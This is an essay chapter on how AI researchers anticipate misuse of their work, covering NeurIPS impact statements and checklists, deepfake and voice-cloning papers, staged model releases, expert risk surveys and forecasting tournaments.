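Conferences can give researchers a direct stake in foreseeing harm because they decide which papers to accept. In 2020 the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest in AI, began requiring everyone who submitted a paper to discuss its possible effects on society. Since then researchers have added checklists, tools that suggest possible harms, rules about what to release, and large surveys of experts. AI papers now mention misuse far more often than the talking-face papers of 1997 to 2002 did, but they are seldom more specific than the scientists Cook interviewed for the *Boston Globe* were.

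### The statements of 2020

The NeurIPS requirement followed a 2018 proposal by the computer scientist Brent Hecht and colleagues, who wanted peer review to cover the likely consequences of research. The conference called the new section a broader impact statement and asked researchers to describe good and bad effects. It gave little guidance, and its rules on rejection conflicted. One page barred reviewers from rejecting a paper solely because of its statement, and another allowed them to reject papers on ethical grounds. Researchers with purely theoretical work could write that it had no foreseeable consequences for society.

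For *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021), Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos put the 1,899 accepted papers in random order and read the statements from the first 300, stopping when new statements added little. Nanayakkara sorted passages into themes that emerged from the reading, and all three discussed the groupings.

| Subject of the statement | Statements (of 300) | Share |
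|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 90 | 30% |
| Bias and fairness | 72 | 24% |
| Robustness and reliability | 64 | 21.3% |
| Privacy | 58 | 19.3% |
| Accuracy | 38 | 12.7% |
| Environment | 30 | 10% |
| Work and employment | 19 | 6.3% |
| Media, including deepfakes and misinformation | 18 | 6% |

Many researchers used the section to repeat the technical merits of their method. Some wrote only about benefits, and one group stated that its work had no negative effects on society. Still, the requirement seems to have had some effect, because an earlier study found that researchers hardly ever discussed benefits or harms to society in influential machine learning papers, which had no such section.

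Two of the counts correspond to questions in the five-question test. In 193 of the 300 statements, or 64.3%, researchers mentioned who might be affected, but this figure includes people who would benefit, whole fields such as healthcare, and other researchers. Only 31 statements, or 10.3%, mentioned timing, usually just to distinguish immediate effects from distant ones. Nanayakkara and colleagues did not count how many statements named a culprit or estimated how likely a harm was.

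A few statements did deal with deliberate misuse. Hong and colleagues, who had made it easier to create images with a neural network, wrote that such tools could "lower the technical entry barrier" for people who want to misuse them, for example to make harmful deepfakes. FakeApp had removed such a barrier two years earlier. Biggs and colleagues, who reconstructed 3D models of people from ambiguous pictures, wrote that their improvement was "unlikely to facilitate misuse of technology which is already available to anyone". Thies's group had defended Face2Face in much the same way, by pointing to what Hollywood could already do. But a small improvement can matter a great deal if it removes the last difficult step.

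### Objections to the requirement

Researchers don't seem to have spent long on these statements. According to the conference's organisers, about 9% of submissions had no statement, and most of the others had one of around 100 words. In a survey of 50 researchers, most of whom had submitted papers to the conference, the majority had spent under two hours on the statement, and many saw it as a burden.

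*Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) describes what might go wrong when AI researchers must write impact statements. Computer scientists may write poor statements because they lack training in the social sciences. Readers may then feel safer than they should, and people may come to treat ethics as a box to tick. The timing is also bad, because university review boards approve research on human subjects before it begins, but researchers write impact statements after finishing the work, when they have little reason to change course and a strong incentive to get the paper accepted.

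An experiment in Britain supports the worry about training. A research council asked nanoscientists applying for funding to list their projects' risks, including effects on society. Most wrote about minor matters such as laboratory safety. Very few mentioned the environment, and none mentioned future effects on society. In interviews, some said they had felt "out of their depth". The applicants who went further had brought in specialists from other disciplines.

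Do, Pang and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 computer scientists for *"That's Important, but..."*. The interviewees generally thought it important to consider unintended consequences but rarely did so, because they had no established procedure and their careers depended on publishing quickly.

Prunkl and colleagues also see advantages in these statements, since researchers know the limits of their methods better than anyone and an early statement can give regulators time to prepare. As with the OTA reports, though, a statement can help regulators prepare only if they read it.

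Enforcement was light. Reviewers could flag a paper, and if it was technically strong, the organisers sent it to ethics advisers. They sent 13 papers, rejected four of them and accepted seven on condition that the researchers revise their statement or remove a problematic data set. The organisers accepted 1,899 papers in total, so very few researchers had reason to worry about this review.

### The checklist that replaced them

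NeurIPS has since replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist. For each question, researchers answer yes, no or "not applicable" and add a short justification. One question is whether the paper discusses both positive and negative effects on society. Another is whether it describes safeguards for the release of data or models with a high risk of misuse. The accompanying guidelines suggest safeguards, such as restricted access, and tell researchers to consider malicious uses as well as failures.

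The guidelines use deepfakes to explain how far ahead researchers need to look. Researchers who improve the quality of image generators should mention that people could use them to make deepfakes for disinformation, but those who find a faster general method of training neural networks need not mention that it would also speed up the making of deepfakes.

The guidelines sensibly exempt general methods and tools, since otherwise nearly every paper in the field would carry the same warning. But the Reddit user who made deepfakes in 2017 relied mainly on such methods and tools rather than on programs made for faces. The guidelines' example of harm is disinformation, although most victims of deepfakes are women shown in sexual pictures. A researcher in a hurry is likely to cite the same harm as the example.

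### What two face papers of 2026 contain

*Seeing Speech* (Kim, Hwang and Kim, 2026) presents a program that animates a 3D model of a face from a sound recording. The program divides lip and jaw movement into three directions (spreading, opening and pushing forward) and learns which patterns of movement go with which sounds. It then adjusts neighbouring points on the face so that they move together. The 24 people in a viewing test preferred its results to those of seven other programs.

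The paper's one sentence on misuse is that better animation "raises the risk of misuse for generating deceptive content such as deepfakes". The next sentence encourages others to develop detection methods and release such technology responsibly. Kim, Hwang and Kim answered "not applicable" to the question about safeguards because their program produces the movements of a 3D model, not realistic pictures.

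That answer is only partly convincing. A forger would need a second program to turn the moving model into film, but such programs have existed since *Deep Video Portraits* in 2018. The researchers also recommend that others release their work responsibly, but they promise to release their own code once a conference accepts the paper and attach no conditions.

Robbins, an independent researcher, discusses misuse at greater length in *Adaptive Identity Anchoring* (2026), which proposes a way to improve the training of programs that swap faces in video. No film exists of one person's face giving another person's performance, so the training material has to be synthetic. An existing system swaps the face in the first and last frames of a real clip and generates the rest, which lets the face drift away from the intended person's likeness. Robbins proposes to compare every generated frame with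 a real photograph of that person, insert another swapped frame where the resemblance is worst, and repeat until every frame is good enough or the program reaches a limit. A further step would copy fine skin texture and camera grain from the original film. Robbins has not run the experiments but describes which results would refute the proposal.

In the ethics statement, Robbins admits that the texture step "would remove one of the commonly used visual tells of synthetic faces", overly smooth skin. Researchers rarely state so plainly what a method would take away from people trying to spot fakes. Robbins requires consent from everyone whose face appears in the film or the photographs, as well as watermarks and, where appropriate, visible labels. Like Ezzat's watermarks in 2002, these rules constrain only people who intend to follow them.

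| Statement | Which harm | Who to whom | Route | When | How likely or large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues, 2020 | "Harmful DeepFakes": too vague | Less skilled misusers; victims not given | Easier image-making: specific | Not given | "Potential" |
| Kim, Hwang and Kim, 2026 | "Deceptive content": too vague | Not given | Better facial animation: specific | Not given | Raises the risk |
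| Robbins, 2026 | More realistic fakes, but no named use | People who have not consented, by implication | Natural skin texture: very specific | Not given | Not given |

These researchers describe the route to misuse well but say little about anything else. That is to be expected, since the route is what they study. Terzopoulos and Brand left the same gaps in 2002, but they had no deepfake cases to consult. The word "deepfake" may even make it easier to be vague now, because a writer can use it to refer to many harms without specifying one. Two papers can't represent a field, and a laboratory may discuss misuse in more detail than it publishes.

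### Tools that suggest harms

Several groups have tried to help developers think of harms before they build anything. Saxena, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *AI Mismatches*, collected 774 cases, including 261 cases of harm. The rest were common products and industry projects. They used these cases to make seven charts on which a team can place an idea for a new product. The charts compare how well an AI system needs to perform with how well it is likely to perform. For example, a program that transcribes voicemail can make mistakes and still be useful, but one that transcribes court hearings can't.

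Saxena and colleagues left out deliberate misuse such as deepfake pornography because it was outside their subject. Their method could not have found it anyway, because it looks for gaps between required and actual performance. A nudify app harms women when it works exactly as its maker intended, and a voice-cloning program also works as intended when a thief uses it. The group tried its charts on six examples and calls this a preliminary assessment.

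Other tools use language models to produce the list. Farsight, which Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues presented in 2024, shows developers news reports of related incidents while they write instructions for an AI system. It also uses a language model to suggest who might use the system, who else it might affect and how it might hurt them. In a study with 42 people who build AI prototypes, participants were better at identifying harms on their own after using Farsight.

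This is useful evidence that such a tool can teach people to look for possible harms, but it doesn't show that the harms on the list are the ones that will happen, or that developers change their products as a result. A language model can easily name forty abuses of a face-swapping program, and its list would surely include sexual fakes now that the training data is full of news about them. A fairer test would be to train a model only on documents from before 2002, ask it about the MIT talking-face program, and count the false alarms for each correct prediction.

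### Deciding what to release

Researchers who foresee a misuse can still choose what to publish. OpenAI ran the best-known experiment in limiting publication with GPT-2, a program that continues any text a user gives it. In February 2019 the company announced the program but held back the full version, because it feared people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. It released a small version first and larger ones in May and August. When it released the full version in November, it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far.

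Nobody can tell from this whether the delay worked or the danger was small. The delay was also incomplete. Hagendorff points out that while OpenAI and other companies were withholding their strongest models, the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence had a website that would write fake news on any subject, and a programmer called Adam King had put a public text generator online.

In the same year, Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019) argued in *Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research* that researchers have options between releasing everything and releasing nothing. They can choose what to release, from a rough idea to a finished program. They can also choose when, for instance after a fixed delay or once defences are ready, and to whom, for instance only to people who have passed a check. For programs that imitate people, Ovadya and Whittlestone list four precautions: the consent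 of the person imitated, output that detectors can still recognise, watermarks, and a central record of every alteration. They call none of these perfect and recommend combining them.

Ovadya and Whittlestone trace how a capability comes to be misused regularly. Someone with bad intentions has to learn that it exists and believe that it would help. They then need the skill or a ready-made program, and a way to fit it into what they already do. They will stop if the results aren't worth the effort. The paper's example is voice cloning. Criminals already ran telephone scams, and in the United States they could easily make a call appear to come from a relative's number, so a cloned voice would fit easily into these scams.

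Someone can intervene at each step, but progress along the path is hard to reverse. Ovadya and Whittlestone compare it to a ratchet, because people rarely lose access to a tool once they have it. They therefore object when researchers argue that a method must be safe because nobody has abused it yet. Face2Face had not become an easy-to-use product after three years, which they thought made harmful use much less likely, though not impossible.

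They point out that a published warning can itself give criminals the idea, which they call an attention hazard, but that companies may not build defences without public concern. The synthetic media record suggests that the risk of giving people the idea is small when those who might misuse a technique are already committing the same abuse by other means. Hobbyists were putting actresses' faces on naked bodies long before any researcher could have suggested it. The risk is greater for an abuse that nobody has attempted.

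Hagendorff proposes criteria for deciding when to hold research back, including the size of the possible harm, how soon it could come, and how much skill it would take to cause. In his table, harm is small if it affects "single individuals" and large if it affects whole societies. Taken literally, this scale would put a sexual fake of a schoolgirl at the bottom and a fake presidential speech at the top. A reviewer would need to multiply the harm to each victim by the number of victims.

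Whether openness helps attackers or defenders depends on the misuse. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, compared AI research with computer security, where people often publish software flaws so that developers will fix them. They argued that AI researchers can't assume the same result. Publication helps defenders only if a fix exists, works, and can spread quickly, and many misuses of AI exploit people and institutions, which are slow to change.

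A public demonstration of voice cloning does some good, because a company that hears about voice fraud can adopt a call-back rule the same day. But a woman who hears that strangers can make sexual fakes from her photographs can do very little about it, short of removing every picture of herself from the Internet. A researcher could therefore publicly warn about both misuses without releasing working code for either.

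OpenAI was cautious about releasing Voice Engine, which can clone a voice from a 15-second recording. When the company described the program in March 2024, it gave access only to a small group of partners, who had to obtain the speaker's consent and tell listeners that the voice was artificial. OpenAI also watermarked the output and urged banks to stop using voices to verify customers. A year later it still had not released the program to the public.

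OpenAI's restriction kept one good voice-cloning tool away from thieves, but others had been on sale for years. The company's advice to banks may have been more useful, because it would protect customers against every voice-cloning program. That advice came 25 years after Pellom and Hansen showed that altered voices could defeat speaker verification.

### Forecasts that someone can score

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent survey of expert opinion on AI risk. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then change their minds. In three rounds between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries rated 24 kinds of risk. They rated severity only for risks in areas they knew, dividing 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over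 the next five years. The highest level, "catastrophic", means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy.

The experts put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks if governments and companies carry on as they are. Their highest estimates were 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks. They put false or misleading information at 12.8%. Even with practical, affordable precautions, their estimates were above 10% for five risks and above 5% for all 24.

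These forecasts are better than most of the warnings about synthetic media because they include a date and a probability, but they are still hard to score. Judges in 2030 could count deaths and dollars, but they would have to agree on whether democracy had suffered catastrophic damage and whether AI was the cause. Even a clear result would do little to show whose forecast was better. If an observer found the experts' highest figure of 21.5% and a sceptic's 1% equally credible, and no such catastrophe happened, her confidence in the sceptic should rise only from 50% to about 56%.

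Saeri and colleagues also list reasons why the figures may be too high. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and each rated the dangers they had studied. Earlier research found that specialists often rate extreme events as much more likely than forecasters with a record of accuracy do.

The scale also affects what the study can show about misuse. The survey had no separate category for sexual images, and its focus on catastrophes favours harms that happen all at once. Disinformation and influence were among the three most worrying risks for 22.1% of the experts. Harm that reaches victims one at a time is hard to find in the survey, as it is in Raza's count of detection papers.

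Forecasting tournaments offer a stricter check, because some of their questions can be answered within a few years. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran one with specialists and "superforecasters", people who had done unusually well in earlier contests. One question was whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters gave this a 2.3% chance and the specialists 8.6%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

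Both groups were too sceptical, although the specialists were less so. Wedding, Rawlins and Crootof made the opposite mistake and expected their events too early. These opposite errors suggest that no simple correction, such as adding ten years to every warning, will work. But the Olympiad question is about what AI can do, not what people will do with it, which Wise found harder to predict. A tournament could ask how many reports of voice-cloning fraud the FBI will receive next year, or how many AI-made videos of child abuse the Internet Watch Foundation will assess. The results could show within a year or two whether anyone can forecast misuse.

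### The evidence dilemma

Governments have to decide what to do before such scores exist. More than 100 scientists, officials and company researchers met in Singapore in May 2026 to agree on priorities for AI safety research. Their report, the 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), discusses what the International AI Safety Report calls the "evidence dilemma". Measures taken early against a new risk may prove unnecessary or ineffective, but waiting for clear evidence may mean neglecting the risk until it has caused harm.

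The evidence dilemma is close to Collingridge's control dilemma, but the main difficulty is justifying action that people might still be able to take. Bengio and colleagues recommend early risk assessment and more openness from developers to get evidence sooner. They also recommend structured methods from fields such as nuclear safety for judging events that have not happened yet.

The dilemma was milder for synthetic media than it looks. Companies did not need proof to adopt the call-back rule, and the hand-made fakes of the 1990s were evidence of sexual misuse before the technology existed.

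Evidence doesn't always lead to action. The Singapore report cites a UNICEF estimate that 1.2 million children in 11 countries had their images turned into sexual deepfakes in one year. Bengio and colleagues consider the science on child safety comparatively mature and say the main obstacle is getting companies to adopt common standards and safeguards that users can't easily remove. Many models that anyone can download still lack such safeguards.

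### Three questions for a new technique

The history of synthetic media suggests that researchers can learn more about likely misuse from people who already commit similar abuse than from the technique itself. Researchers could have asked who already wanted to commit the abuse, how much money and effort it took them at the time, and who would be hurt. This would have taken less time than a scenario workshop.

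| Misuse | Who already wanted it | What it cost without the technique | Who would be hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual face swaps, seen from 2004 | Hobbyists with celebrity pictures; a man who faked girls he knew | Skill, patience and an evening for each picture | Anyone with photographs in the wrong hands |
| Voice fraud, seen from 1999 | Telephone swindlers | A good impressionist, or a bluff that often failed | Employees, bank customers and relatives |
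| Election deepfakes, seen from 2018 | Propagandists | Almost nothing: an old photograph with a false caption | Candidates and voters |

The middle question best distinguishes the three misuses, because all three had willing culprits but the new tools did not help them equally. Hwang argued in 2018 that a new tool changes little for someone whose present method is cheap and effective, and the elections that followed fit his argument. Automatic face swapping saved its users hours of skilled work on every picture, and they produced far more pictures. Voice cloning fell between these two cases, since many swindlers did well without it, as Bateman noted.

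Like the scenario exercise for 2002, the table benefits from hindsight, because its questions come from the cases they now explain. The questions still need testing on techniques whose misuse is uncertain, and Robbins's method for natural skin is a good candidate. People who make sexual fakes would probably like it, but their audience already tolerates flaws. It would help more in a live video call or a false news clip, where a viewer who notices something odd may stop believing. On that reasoning, researchers would first consult payment fraud investigators, who could check the prediction that natural skin will matter more to thieves than to harassers.

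Most laboratories know too little about offenders and victims to answer the questions. A police officer who handles fraud or a charity that supports victims of abuse could answer them in an hour. The nanoscientists who wrote the better risk lists had found such help. Researchers can also read forums where people discuss what they do with a technology. The Singapore report describes a study of a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, where posts on emotional dependence rose sharply almost six months before journalists first reported the problem.

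That example also shows a limit of the three questions. Asking who wants the harm would not have uncovered chatbot dependence, because nobody set out to cause it in the way that hobbyists set out to make fake nudes. The questions also would not reveal a crime that was previously impossible.
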